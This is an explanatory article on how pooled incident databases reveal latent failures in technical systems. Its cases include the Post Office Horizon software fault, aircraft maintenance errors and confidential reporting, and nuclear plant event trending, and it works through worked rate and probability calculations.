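# Pooled incident databases for finding latent failures in deployed technical systems

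## What latent failures are and why records are pooled

A pooled incident database collects event records from many operators and classifies them under a common scheme so that analysts can count them together. Airlines, nuclear plants, offshore oil companies, hospitals and car makers supply records to such databases, and several groups now maintain databases of this kind for artificial intelligence. One of their main uses is to find latent failures, which are faults already present in a working system that have no visible effect until a test, an unusual demand or another fault reveals them. A single operator may encounter a given latent failure once in decades, or never, and will have little reason to suspect that one odd event is part of a pattern.

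A small example is a fault in Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. On 8 October 2015, the subpostmaster who ran the Dalmellington branch sent £8,000 in cash from her main branch to an outreach branch, a part-time service of the kind run from a van or village hall. Horizon recorded the arrival of the money four times, so the outreach branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

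Fujitsu's engineers traced the duplicates to an interrupted log-on. If Horizon forced a user out before the log-on had finished, the log-on script stayed on a stack of incomplete processes. When the user later recorded a cash delivery, she pressed Enter on the last screen, as instructed. Because the stack was not empty, the software then ran the final step again, which recorded the delivery a second time. Each further press added another copy. Fujitsu's *Branch Outreach Issue (Initial Findings)* (2015), a presentation to the Post Office that December, traces the code to the launch of the online version of Horizon in 2010. A search of archived branch files found 47 cases that Fujitsu attributed to this fault. Only one had led to a call to Fujitsu.

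### Active and latent failures

The usual definitions of active and latent failures come from the psychologist James Reason's *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). Active failures are errors and violations with an immediate adverse effect, mostly made by people at the front line, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. Latent failures are decisions or actions whose damaging consequences may lie dormant for a long time, until they combine with a local trigger and breach the system's defences. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are most likely to introduce them. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, the oversight was an active failure. The undermanning and the pressure to keep to a tight schedule were latent failures, present before the ship sailed.

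Reason supported the argument with figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which had found 387 root causes in 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. The institute attributed 52% of the causes to human performance and 33% to design. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That figure depends heavily on how the analysts classified the causes. It matches the share they labelled as failure to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance causes. Including lack of knowledge or training would roughly double the operators' share, though most causes would still lie elsewhere.

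Engineers often use "latent failure" in a narrower sense, for a fault in a component. The US Federal Aviation Administration tightened its certification rules in 2024 to reduce the risk of catastrophe from latent failures in critical aircraft systems such as flight controls, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Cert Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024). Such a fault is in a specific place, and a mechanic or programmer can repair it once someone finds it. A latent weakness in an organisation is harder to locate. It may be a missing procedure, or a habit of dealing with each problem locally and telling nobody.

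The Post Office had both a component fault, the script error, and an organisational weakness in the way staff handled its effects. In 21 of the 47 cases the Post Office issued a correction to the branch's accounts, and in 22 the subpostmaster entered a balancing transaction (four outcomes remained unclear). Each correction put the branch's books right, but nobody passed the case on to the people who could have read the code. In an email chain now among the exhibits of the public inquiry into Horizon, Fujitsu support engineer Anne Chambers found that two branches had received corrections for "miskeyed rems" (remittances of cash). Chambers (2015) also pointed out in *Outreach rems* that users were following an on-screen instruction when they pressed Enter.

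The label attributed a software fault to a typing mistake. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, called this kind of explanation the person approach, which looks for unsafe acts by frontline workers and attributes those acts to forgetfulness or inattention.

Another Horizon fault had a similar history. In 2011 old records left in the system produced wrong balances at a few branches. The two with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office, which wrote off the sums. The error came back a year later, and this time a branch's complaint reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013. Fujitsu had found the root cause by 28 February. This account comes from a note by a Fujitsu engineer, and the High Court (2019), in a case that subpostmasters brought against the Post Office, thought it somewhat disingenuous of him to blame others for the delay. Even so, Fujitsu diagnosed the fault within three days of receiving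 the complaint, which came more than a year after the fault first appeared.

### Four dates

Any latent failure has four dates, and a useful record keeps them apart.

| Date | What it marks | The Dalmellington fault |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | The fault enters the system | 2010, with the launch of Horizon Online |
| First effect | The fault first changes what the system does | 9 March 2011, the earliest case in the archive |
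| Discovered | Someone recognises it as a fault | October 2015 |
| Reported | The finding reaches others who can act on it | 10 December 2015, Fujitsu's presentation to the Post Office |

The dormant period runs from a fault's introduction to its discovery, which here took more than five years. For about the first year the fault had no known effect. For the next four years and seven months it had effects that people misread. On a strict definition the fault was no longer latent during those years, since money was visibly missing from branch accounts. But the fault itself left no visible sign. The Post Office's own barrister argued that an outsider could not have told the software's duplicates from a person's accidental double entry, and the High Court took that as a point in the subpostmasters' favour.

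A latent failure can go unnoticed for years even when it affects many people. The Roanoke Times' *COMPUTER ERROR BLAMED FOR CANCER DEATHS* (1993) reported that a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent gave 1,045 cancer patients radiation doses up to 35% below prescription between 1982 and 1991, and that a 1993 inquiry concluded that errors in a computer program may have contributed to dozens of deaths.

If a log of the Dalmellington case held only the date of the shortfall, 8 October 2015, the entry would look the same whether Fujitsu had installed the faulty code a week or five years earlier. Nobody could use it to calculate the dormant period, or to tell whether to suspect a recent software change or search the old accounts of every similar branch. Even a careful retrospective list can omit when a fault was introduced. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) gives years for each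 of its 29 Horizon entries, but they are mostly the years in which people experienced the effects. For one bug, the parties could not agree when those effects had stopped.

The recorded date of first effect also depends on how far back anyone can search. In mid-October 2015 Chambers could check only two months of data, and found four other cases. In November she scanned files going back to May and found four more, but warned that her method might miss some. The archive search in December traced the fault back to 2011. The first effect listed in a database is the earliest one in the surviving records, and the true first effect may be older.

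### Events, codes and exposure

An incident is generally an event that caused harm or broke a safety requirement, though the exact definition varies by database. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A low-level event is a deviation or defect too minor for official reporting, which an operator records to track trends. *Trending of low level events and near misses to enhance safety performance* (2005), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines near misses at nuclear plants as having no consequences and low-level events as having slight ones. Together they may number several thousand per reactor per year. According to the guide, one alone means little, but an accumulation in the same area may indicate that a programme is missing or has failed.

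Analysts need a coding scheme to notice an accumulation, with fixed categories for the component, how it failed, the cause, and how somebody detected the failure. Coding discards most of the story and keeps the few features analysts can count. It works only if different people would give the same event the same code. Changing the scheme can also create a trend by itself. In an example from the IAEA, a plant adds "change management" to its list of causes, tells everyone, and then sees a rise in events attributed to that cause.

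The Horizon figures depend heavily on how incidents are classified. Fujitsu searched for cash pouches whose identifier appeared twice and found 112, at 88 branches. It attributed 19 to use of a "Previous" key during scanning, 46 to acceptance of one pouch at two counters, and 47 to the log-on fault. Software fixes in April 2010 and January 2011 had ended the first two faults. The High Court treated all 112 as occurrences of the Dalmellington bug, more than double the 47 that Fujitsu attributed to the log-on fault. The Post Office argued that two of the 47 were not this bug, because the branches were not outreach branches. Fujitsu's division is better for estimating a rate because it is based on the mechanism of each fault.

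A rate also needs a denominator. This is the exposure, meaning the amount of operation in which events could have occurred, such as flight hours, component hours or requests to an AI model. In late 2015 the Post Office had about 11,075 branches. About 950 could send cash to one another, including 473 outreach branches, where Chambers thought the fault most likely to appear. Forty-seven cases in five years come to about 0.02 per year for each outreach branch, but 0.0008 for each branch in the whole network, which makes the fault look more than twenty times rarer. The number of cash deliveries that staff entered by hand would have been a better denominator than either branch count, since only those deliveries could trigger the fault.

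### The arithmetic of pooling

Take a fault that shows itself 0.02 times per site-year, roughly the Horizon rate. One site can expect 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 events in five years. To turn an expected number into probabilities, analysts usually assume a Poisson process: events occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k events is then

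P(k) = mᵏ e⁻ᵐ / k!

With m = 0.1, a site has a 90.5% chance of no events, a 9.0% chance of exactly one, and about a 0.5% chance of two or more. Nearly every site therefore has either no events or a single event that could just as well be someone's mistake. A hundred such sites together have 500 site-years of exposure and ten expected events. The chance of fewer than two events across the pool is about 0.05%.

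Real events fit the assumption only roughly. If the 47 Horizon cases had followed it, about two of the 473 outreach branches would have had more than one case. Fujitsu's dated list shows seven, including one branch with five cases between 2011 and 2015. Two branches had both their cases on a single day, which suggests those cases were not independent. The rate also varied, with six to nine cases a year up to 2014 and 16 in 2015. Such clustering makes a repeat at one site more likely than the formula predicts and widens the uncertainty around a pooled rate. A common-cause failure, in which one shared cause disables several components, violates the assumption more severely. Pooling still had the advantage here, because 29 of the 36 branches on the list had a single case, and even the branch with five never made a call that reached Fujitsu.

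A record with no events in it is informative too, within limits. Under the Poisson assumption the probability of seeing nothing in an exposure T, when the true rate is r, is e⁻ʳᵀ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the limit is the rate for which rT = 3, so

r = 3 / T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Five incident-free years at one site are enough to exclude only rates above 3/5 = 0.6 per year, thirty times the rate in the example. Pooling five incident-free years from each of a hundred sites makes it possible to exclude rates above 3/500 = 0.006 per year.

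The rule works only if any event that happened would have been recorded. Fujitsu received no calls about the log-on fault from 2011 to 2014, so for those four years at 473 branches the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.0016 per branch-year. The archive shows 31 cases in the same period, about ten times that limit. Calls to Fujitsu were a poor way to detect the fault, and counting them over more branches or more years would not have fixed that. Detection is even harder for equipment that stands idle until an emergency, so operators have to look for failures by proof test, a periodic test of functions that normal operation never uses.

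### What a pooled database has to do

Reason compared latent failures to pathogens resident in the body, and conceded that the comparison would be worthless if people could identify the failures only after an accident. He argued that accident reports supply too little information, too late. The state of the equipment and the organisation could provide earlier signals, but in 1990 few organisations had any way to collect them.

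A pooled database is one such channel. Its staff must receive records from operators, including records of events that someone has already put right. They must code the records consistently, count them against exposure, and send their findings back to the operators, who can then check their own systems. At the Post Office, the first step failed because news of local corrections did not reach Fujitsu. The last step also failed because, as the High Court noted, the Post Office did not disclose the fault more widely once Fujitsu knew about it.

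## Aircraft maintenance errors and confidential reporting

A mechanic's mistake may have no effect for weeks, whereas a pilot's usually affects the same flight. An aircraft can return to service with a part loose or missing and fly normally until a flight puts enough load on it to cause a failure. In *Latent Failures in the Hangar*, Hobbs (2004) cited the extreme case of a Boeing 747 that flew for seven years after an improper repair to its rear pressure bulkhead, until the bulkhead failed. He also quoted a manager who complained that some errors were more than two and a half years old when discovered, and that the mechanics no longer remembered them.

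Maintenance generates a lot of paperwork, but many errors are never recorded in it. In a 1998 survey of Australian maintenance engineers, over 60% reported correcting another engineer's error without documenting it. Such a repair removes the evidence along with the fault, as the corrections to branch accounts did at the Post Office. Over 30% of the licensed engineers had also decided in the previous year to skip a functional check or engine run that might have revealed an earlier mistake.

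### Continental Express Flight 2574

On the evening of 10 September 1991, mechanics in Houston began to replace the de-icing boots on the tail of a Continental Express Embraer 120, a turboprop airliner. The boots are strips bonded to the leading edges, the detachable front sections of the horizontal tail. About 47 screws on top and about as many underneath held each leading edge in place. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used interviews to reconstruct the night's work in its report, *Britt Airways, Inc., d/b/a Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992).

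Two evening-shift mechanics started on the right side. An inspector who had volunteered to help climbed on top of the tail, some 20 feet up, and took out the upper screws on the right, then those on the left. He put the screws in a bag and left it on the lift. Nobody on the ground could see that only the lower screws now held the left leading edge.

About half an hour before the 22:30 shift change, the night-shift supervisor asked a man in charge of a different aircraft whether work on the left side had started. The man looked up at the tail and said no, so the supervisor decided to postpone work on the left boot to another night. The night-shift inspector came in early and read the handover sheet before the evening inspector had written on it. The evening inspector later wrote only that he had helped to remove the boots. One mechanic gave a spoken handover to a night-shift colleague who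 did not end up working on the aircraft. That colleague saw the bag of screws and passed the message to another man, who later did not recall it. The evening supervisor had left the work cards in a package for the night shift, so the mechanics never wrote on them that the job was unfinished.

The night shift moved the aircraft outside and finished the right side in the dark. At 07:00 the aircraft flew to Laredo without incident. On the way back, at about 10:03, it was descending through 11,500 feet at 260 knots when the left leading edge tore off. The tail lost much of the downward force that holds the nose up, and the aircraft pitched down and broke apart. All 14 people on board died.

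The dormant period was about twelve hours and included one complete flight, to Laredo. The aircraft never exceeded 216 knots on that flight, but it was flying at 260 knots when the failure occurred. Air pressure on a surface rises with the square of the speed, so it was (260/216)² ≈ 1.45 times as great at the moment of failure. The NTSB found that the peak downward force on the tail had been at least 30% lower on the first flight. The uneventful trip to Laredo was therefore poor evidence that the tail was sound. One passenger later said that vibrations on that flight had rattled the drink can on his tray. He had asked to change seats without telling the crew why, and other passengers recalled nothing unusual.

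According to the NTSB, a proper handover by any one of four people would probably have prevented the crash. It also found earlier lapses at the airline, including a repaired elevator that a mechanic had balanced on homemade blocks. After the crash, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) team inspected the airline's maintenance programme and found very few safety deficiencies. The NTSB thought the inspection was too narrow, and observed that once staff had completed and signed off a job, a later inspector would not notice a missing handover note. Maintenance staff knew how they really did handovers, but had little reason to volunteer that information.

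### How ASRS handles a report

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the model for several proposals for AI incident reporting, began after a crash that another airline could have warned about. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew thought their approach clearance allowed them to descend at once to 1,800 feet. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

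The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting and analysing the reports.

A mechanic who realises after work that he signed for a check he did not finish can report it to NASA on the ASRS maintenance form, which dates from 1996. Analysts with aviation experience read the report within a few days and look first for urgent hazards. If they find one, they send an alert without the mechanic's name to the FAA, the manufacturer or anyone else who can act. They match the report with any others about the same event and may telephone him with questions. They then return the strip of the form that carries his name, stamped with the date as proof that he reported, and keep no copy. After removing other identifying details, they code the aircraft,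 the component, the problem, the contributing factors, and who detected the problem and when. Analysts fully code only some reports, which then enter a public database, and some of these also appear in NASA's monthly newsletter, *Callback*.

Confidentiality alone would not protect the mechanic if an FAA inspector found the unfinished check independently. Section 91.25 of the Federal Aviation Regulations bars the FAA from using his ASRS report against him, but it may still record a violation that it learns of in another way. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, it will nevertheless waive the fine or suspension if he meets four conditions:

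- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found him in violation in the previous five years.
- He sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he became aware of it or should have.

The alternative starting date in the last condition matters for latent failures because a mechanic who discovers in March a mistake he made in January can still qualify. The programme does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. A mechanic can therefore protect himself by reporting a loose part before it causes a crash, but not afterwards.

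NASA's ASRS has received about 100,000 reports a year in recent years, most of them from pilots. Only about 2% of ASRS reports concern maintenance, according to *Maintenance Error Data* (2011), an industry comparison of pooled studies. Langer and Braithwaite (2016) described a smaller gap for incident reports in general, with one-tenth as many for maintenance as for flight operations, and noted that a culture of blame can discourage mechanics from reporting.

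### MEDA and the British pool

An ASRS report usually gives one person's account, but an airline investigating its own error can interview everyone involved. Boeing designed the Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA) to standardize these investigations, and about 50 airlines used it by 2004, according to Hobbs. The investigator first records the event, meaning the delay, damage or injury that drew attention, and then selects the maintenance error that caused it from a fixed list. The investigator then works through a checklist of contributing factors under headings such as information, tools, lighting and communication between shifts.

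One worked example in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Aircraft Maintenance Incident Analysis* (2009) concerns a Boeing 757 whose nosewheel bearing disintegrated on landing at Malaga in January 1997. An engineer flew out from Britain, changed both nosewheels, and smoothed away the damage to the axle. After the next flight, the axle broke as the aircraft left the runway at Birmingham. The overheated bearing had made the metal brittle, and the smoothing had thinned the axle wall by a third.

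| Part of the MEDA form | Entry for the Boeing 757 |
|---|---|
| Event | Nosewheel axle broke after landing |
| Error | Engineer did not detect the heat damage; improper repair |
| Contributing factors | Inspection instructions not supplied; lack of task knowledge; procedure not followed |
| Safeguard that failed | Rule that technical services must approve repairs outside the repair manual |

The manual called for an internal inspection of the axle after a bearing failure, but this instruction was in a different chapter from the one the planner had printed for the engineer. An airline reading this entry could change how it prepares work packages. An entry that recorded only "engineer error" would give the airline much less information about what to change.

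The CAA objected that the MEDA form lists a breach of procedure as a contributing factor without recording what led to it. For example, the Malaga engineer smoothed the axle without authority, and the form does not show why. The version the CAA used also lacks a box for the date of the error, though it has boxes for the date of the event and the shift on which the error occurred. An analyst can therefore work out the dormant period only if the investigator put the date of the error in the free text.

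In Britain, the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), run by an independent trust, used CAA funding to set up CHIRP-MEMS, a database of companies' investigations of maintenance errors. Most of its material comes from MEDA investigations. *Maintenance Error Data* reports that installation errors, failure to follow approved instructions, and servicing errors were much more common in the database than any other type from 2005 to 2010.

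Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. Hobbs warned that maintenance contractors might not draw attention to minor incidents for fear of losing the next contract. At the time, some large US airlines were outsourcing up to 80% of their maintenance.

### Which errors dominated

The CAA's study drew on the Mandatory Occurrence Reporting scheme, under which the aviation industry must by law report certain kinds of event. The analysts began with 3,982 maintenance-related reports from 1996 to 2006, all about jets weighing more than 5,700 kg. They discarded 698, either because a component had simply failed or because the report did not clearly describe a maintenance error. They sorted the other 3,284 into three types.

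| Error type | Reports | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect maintenance action | 1,744 | 53% | Part fitted incorrectly (666) |
| Ineffective maintenance control | 861 | 26% | Failure to control a scheduled task (265) |
| Incomplete maintenance | 679 | 21% | Part not fitted (308) |

The order depends partly on how the scheme divides the errors. A part "not set correctly" counts as incorrect maintenance if the engineer seems to have used the wrong method, and as incomplete maintenance if the engineer seems to have used the right method but stopped too soon. An analyst who has only a few lines of text and cannot interview anyone would often struggle to tell the two apart. Together, the two categories account for 747 reports, more than the 666 incorrect fittings.

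Cabin equipment produced more reports than any other aircraft system, and escape slides alone accounted for about 8% of the total. A badly packed slide has no effect until an evacuation, when people may die in an accident they could otherwise have survived. Yet only two of the 21 maintenance errors that the CAA rated as high risk involved cabin equipment. The rating measures danger to the aircraft, so it gives little weight to faults that matter only after a crash.

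The CAA's coding scheme had no category for how errors were discovered. The agency's summaries of the 21 high-risk cases suggest that most came to light when something broke, caught fire or moved wrongly in service. On one jet, both ailerons deflected fully during cruise because someone had misrigged the control cables. But these cases are a poor guide to the other reports, because an error caught in the hangar is unlikely to be rated high-risk. The study therefore cannot show the fraction of errors that inspections caught before flight.

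Hobbs and Kanki (2008), in *Patterns of Error in Confidential Maintenance Incident Reports*, worked from ASRS reports and looked for features that tend to occur together. They used correspondence analysis, which starts from a table of counts, for instance with types of error in the rows and contributing factors in the columns. If rows and columns were unrelated, the expected count in each cell would be

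expected count = row total × column total / grand total

The method measures how far the real counts differ from these values and places categories with similar patterns close together on a map. The maps showed patterns that would have been hard to find by reading the reports one at a time.

*Maintenance Error Data* summarises the NASA work on about 1,600 maintenance reports from 1996 to 2002. Violations were the most common type of error, followed by mistakes from lack of knowledge and then by memory lapses. Violations were associated with problems of management and supervision, while knowledge-based mistakes were associated with poor procedures and training. About 44% of the reports described errors in information sources. In his 2004 paper, by contrast, Hobbs called memory failures the most common cognitive failure in maintenance incidents. The immunity rule may explain part of the difference,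 because it gives a mechanic who fears he has broken a regulation a reason to write to NASA, but not one who forgot a cap and then went back for it.

### Can voluntary reports give rates?

The main objection to voluntary reports is that nobody knows what share of events people report. A rise in reports may therefore mean more errors or a greater willingness to report them. NASA attaches a similar caution to ASRS data and treats its counts as the minimum number of events that occurred.

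Mandatory reports have the same weakness. In the CAA's data, maintenance fell from 16.4% of all reports in 1997 to 5.9% in 2003, and the CAA suggested that its human-factors training was part of the reason. The number of maintenance reports did drop, from 358 in 2000 to 245 in 2003, but much of the fall in the percentage came from growth in other kinds of report. There were 330 maintenance reports in both 1997 and 2006, while the total for all subjects rose from 2,011 to 5,256. When the maintenance count rose by a third after 2003, the CAA pointed to a 2004 rule that made maintenance companies manage errors formally, which may have uncovered more of them. That is plausible, because an increase in the share of errors reported from 50% to 67% would account for the whole rise even if the true number of errors had stayed constant. But a decrease in the share reported could also explain the earlier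 fall, and the CAA did not divide any of these counts by flight hours.

Defenders of voluntary reporting reply that it is meant to reveal mechanisms, which a rate would hide. Hobbs gave two examples. On one twin-engined jet, mechanics had to disconnect the air-pressure lines to a flight computer to reach another component, and sometimes forgot to reconnect them. During a wheel change, a spacer tended to stick to the old wheel, so mechanics fitted the new wheel without it. A table of rates would list both errors only as "incomplete installation". A few detailed reports are enough to reveal this kind of problem, and a manufacturer can redesign the part or add a warning without knowing how often the error occurs. The CAA, however, found it almost impossible to establish underlying causes from the mandatory reports. It could complete a MEDA form for only three of its 21 high-risk cases, all with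 the help of separate accident investigations.

Some kinds of uneven reporting also leave the measured links between errors and their causes unchanged. Suppose a table has two types of error, violations and lapses, and two contributing factors, bad manuals and bad lighting. The odds ratio, a standard measure of association, is ad/bc, where a and b are the counts of violations with each factor and c and d are the corresponding counts of lapses. If mechanics are half as likely to report a violation as a lapse, a and b shrink by half relative to c and d, and the ratio stays the same. A general reluctance to mention lighting also cancels out. The ratio is misleading only if reporting depends on the combination of error and factor, for example if people more readily admit to a violation when they can blame a bad manual. That seems quite likely in reports from people seeking immunity.

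An incident database can also lack a failure mechanism if the people who know about it think it normal. Aerossurance's *A319 Double Cowling Loss and Fire*, a consultancy's summary of a British accident investigation, describes how two technicians stopped at the wrong aircraft. The danger of unlatched cowlings was already well known, and one of the CAA's MEDA forms concerns an A320 that lost a cowling for that reason in January 2000. The operator's database contained no earlier cases of technicians going to the wrong aircraft, although all five maintenance staff whom the investigators interviewed had experienced such a mix-up.

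Fear is another reason people don't report errors. *The Transition From Event Reports to Measurable Organizational Impact* (Avers, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes an FAA workshop at which 23 specialists ranked the problems of event reporting. They put resistance to data collection first and individual trust second, ahead of consistency in analysis.

Interviews and surveys can fill some of these gaps, because the researcher chooses whom to ask. For the ATSB's *Human Factors in Airline Maintenance*, Australian investigators interviewed technicians face to face and collected accounts of 86 incidents. They found that people on duty between 02:00 and 04:00 were more likely to have an incident than people on duty at other hours. That comparison requires exposure data, here the number of people at work at each hour, which a file of voluntary reports does not contain.

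## Nuclear plant event reports and trends in minor events

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, that was running at 9% of full power. A false signal had closed a feedwater valve and cut off the water to one of the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose, and the relief valve opened to lower it. The valve opened and closed nine times, then stayed open, and the circuit began to lose water.

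The operators judged how full the circuit was by the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure. The relief valve is at the top of this tank, so the leak drew water up into the tank while steam formed elsewhere in the circuit. The level rose to its maximum even though the reactor was losing water. The operators apparently trusted the level and interfered with the emergency pumps that were injecting more water. After 20 to 25 minutes they realised what had happened and stopped the leak by closing the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

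According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission record *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, a relay was missing from the relief valve's control circuit. This was a latent failure, but the record does not give its start date, and the entry for duration is "N/A".

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that several people had understood the danger. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official warned in January 1978 that operators could make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, sent his own analysis to both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but neither passed any of these warnings on to the utilities that ran similar reactors.

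On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A control-room light showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. They feared that the circuit would overfill, so they cut the emergency injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had not cut the injection. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, attributed their response to their training.

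The accident also exposed a latent failure in the charcoal filters for radioactive iodine. They worked less well than designed, apparently because improper use had already depleted some of the charcoal. The NRC had waived the required test of the filters in one building and had never required a test in the other.

Davis-Besse's operator had reported the 1977 event within two weeks, and both the manufacturer and the regulator had investigated it. But the findings did not reach other operators, just as United Airlines' warning never reached TWA. Several reforms from 1979 onward addressed this. By September 1979, an NRC advisory committee had reviewed the event reports from 1976 to 1978 (NRC, 1980). US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share operating experience. In 1984, a new NRC rule standardised which events every plant must report.

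### Three layers of reports

A US nuclear plant must send the NRC a Licensee Event Report within 60 days of discovering certain events. These include shutdowns required by the plant's safety limits, unplanned starts of safety systems, and conditions that could have prevented a safety function. The time limit runs from discovery, so a fault that has been dormant for ten years is still reportable.

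The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) pools event reports from different countries. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) set it up in 1978, and in 1983 the IAEA extended it to all its members with nuclear power programmes. National authorities choose which events to submit, mainly those with lessons for other countries. Plants keep most records of low-level events and near misses in their own files.

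| Layer | Who receives the reports | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | Authorities in 35 countries | 246 reports in 2015–2017 |
| Licensee Event Reports | NRC | 1,453 studied from 2007–2011, about 2.8 per reactor per year |
| Low-level events and near misses | The plant itself | About 6,000 per reactor per year in one IAEA example |

*Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (NEA and IAEA, 2020) gives the IRS figures, and *Operating Events Ranking Tool OPERATE* (Šimić, 2014) gives the US count. In the IAEA example, the plant fully investigates fewer than six of its 6,000 events and partly investigates up to 60. It corrects the consequences of about 600 and uses the rest only for trends.

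Even the top layer does not reliably prevent repeat events. The NEA and IAEA found events in the 2015–2017 reports that resembled those of earlier years, and inferred that countries had not always carried out the corrective actions effectively. They also described how a change of staff can reveal a latent failure, because experienced maintenance workers compensate for small defects in an old written procedure, while newcomers follow it as written.

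In one example from the IAEA guide, a mechanic had to fit a blank flange, a plate that seals a pipe, after a pressure test on an airlock in a reactor building. The procedure did not specify where to put it, because the people who usually did the job knew. He put it on the air supply line and left the airlock pipe open. Over the next 15 hours, people opened the inner door 18 times for about 100 seconds each, breaching the containment for 30 minutes in total. This continued until another mechanic, who had done the job before, heard about it at a shift handover.

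The case for collecting minor events rests on the claim that they share causes with serious ones. The IAEA cites experience for this but gives no statistics. Its own guide suggests the claim has limits, since it warns that the precursors of injuries to workers differ from those of reactor accidents. In one event, a craftsman saw a defect on a pump flange that he could fix in five minutes, and started without telling the control room. An operator then ran an automatic test that opened a valve, and water flooded the building. Counting injuries and unsafe acts would probably have given no warning of this.

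### From an event to a probability of core damage

A reactor accident requires several failures at once, so analysts can examine how many of them had already occurred in an event. The NRC has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. It calculates a conditional probability of core damage, which is the probability that the event would have damaged the core, given what had already failed.

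The analyst draws an event tree, which branches at each safety function according to whether it works. For Davis-Besse the tree starts with the leak through the relief valve. It then asks whether the reactor shuts down, whether the steam generators remove heat, whether the emergency pumps inject water, and whether they can later recirculate it. Anything that failed in the real event receives a failure probability of 1. Anything that worked keeps its ordinary probability of failure, since its success may have been luck. The conditional probability is then

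P(core damage | event) = sum, over all branches that end in damage, of the product of the probabilities along the branch

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that operators fail to close the block valve in time in 10% of such events, that injection then fails in 2% of those cases, and that recirculation fails in 1% of the cases where injection works. Failed injection contributes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 and failed recirculation about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, for a total of 0.003, or three in a thousand. The NRC classifies an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

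A latent failure found by a test needs a different calculation, because no accident had begun. The analyst compares the expected frequency of core damage with the equipment failed, F₁, and with it working, F₀, and multiplies the difference by the time t for which the equipment was out of action:

increase in probability = (F₁ − F₀) × t

If the failure raised the frequency by 0.0002 per year and lasted three months, the increase is 0.0002 × 0.25 = 0.00005. The same failure, unnoticed for five years, would score twenty times higher. The dormant period therefore matters as much as the component's importance. If the start of the failure is unknown, analysts commonly assume it began halfway between the last successful test and the discovery.

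Any assessment of the Davis-Besse event depends on which conditions the analyst holds fixed and on the risk model. The core was producing little heat at 9% power, but the manufacturer's engineer was worried about the same event at full power. According to the NRC record, the Reactor Safety Study of 1974, the main US risk study at the time, had not considered systems of the type that sent the false signal. But the study had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large ones on which the NRC concentrated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that, after more than 400 reactor-years of US operation, the industry should have expected such an accident.

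### Trending minor events step by step

The IAEA guide recommends looking for changes in the number of minor events, because nobody can draw an event tree for each of 6,000 a year.

Staff have to report events that seem trivial. At one plant in eastern Europe, a worker checking indicator bulbs during a routine test switched off an entire train, one of three parallel sets of safety equipment. The plant had recently replaced part of that train's electrical supply. The new part followed the national standard and the old part followed the original Soviet one, so their connections did not match. Something similar had happened a month earlier, but staff had only put a short note in the instrument department's log. The plant investigated the second time because the worker happened to be at the morning meeting and could say that the problem needed further analysis.

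The guide has 17 categories of cause codes, with subdivisions, and an event can have several codes. In one near miss, a technician left the room during a test of train 1, came back, and was about to open the cabinet for train 4. He usually worked on the neighbouring reactor, where the train 4 cabinet is the one by the door. The guide codes this as an interruption and a failure to self-check. It also has a code for equipment layout but doesn't apply it here, even though the difference in layout between the two reactors made the mistake easy to make. An analyst who counts these codes would conclude that technicians need to be more careful, and might never examine the cabinet layout.

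To compare human errors across periods, the analyst may divide the number of errors by person-hours worked. If errors double from 30 to 60 during a refuelling outage while hours triple, the error rate falls by a third. Event counts can also vary by season. In the US reports that Šimić studied, April, May and October each had about 25% more events than the average month, perhaps because many plants refuel in spring and autumn.

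A Pareto chart ranks the categories by size, which shows whether a few of them make up about 80% of the total. The chart covers a single period, so the analyst also needs to plot the largest categories over the previous six to twelve months.

The IAEA suggests a review when a month's event count is more than two standard deviations above or below the mean. The mean and standard deviation should be calculated without the month under review. If that month is included as one of only six, it cannot be more than √5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme its count. For example, after five months with two events each, a month with three events gets the same score as a month with twenty.

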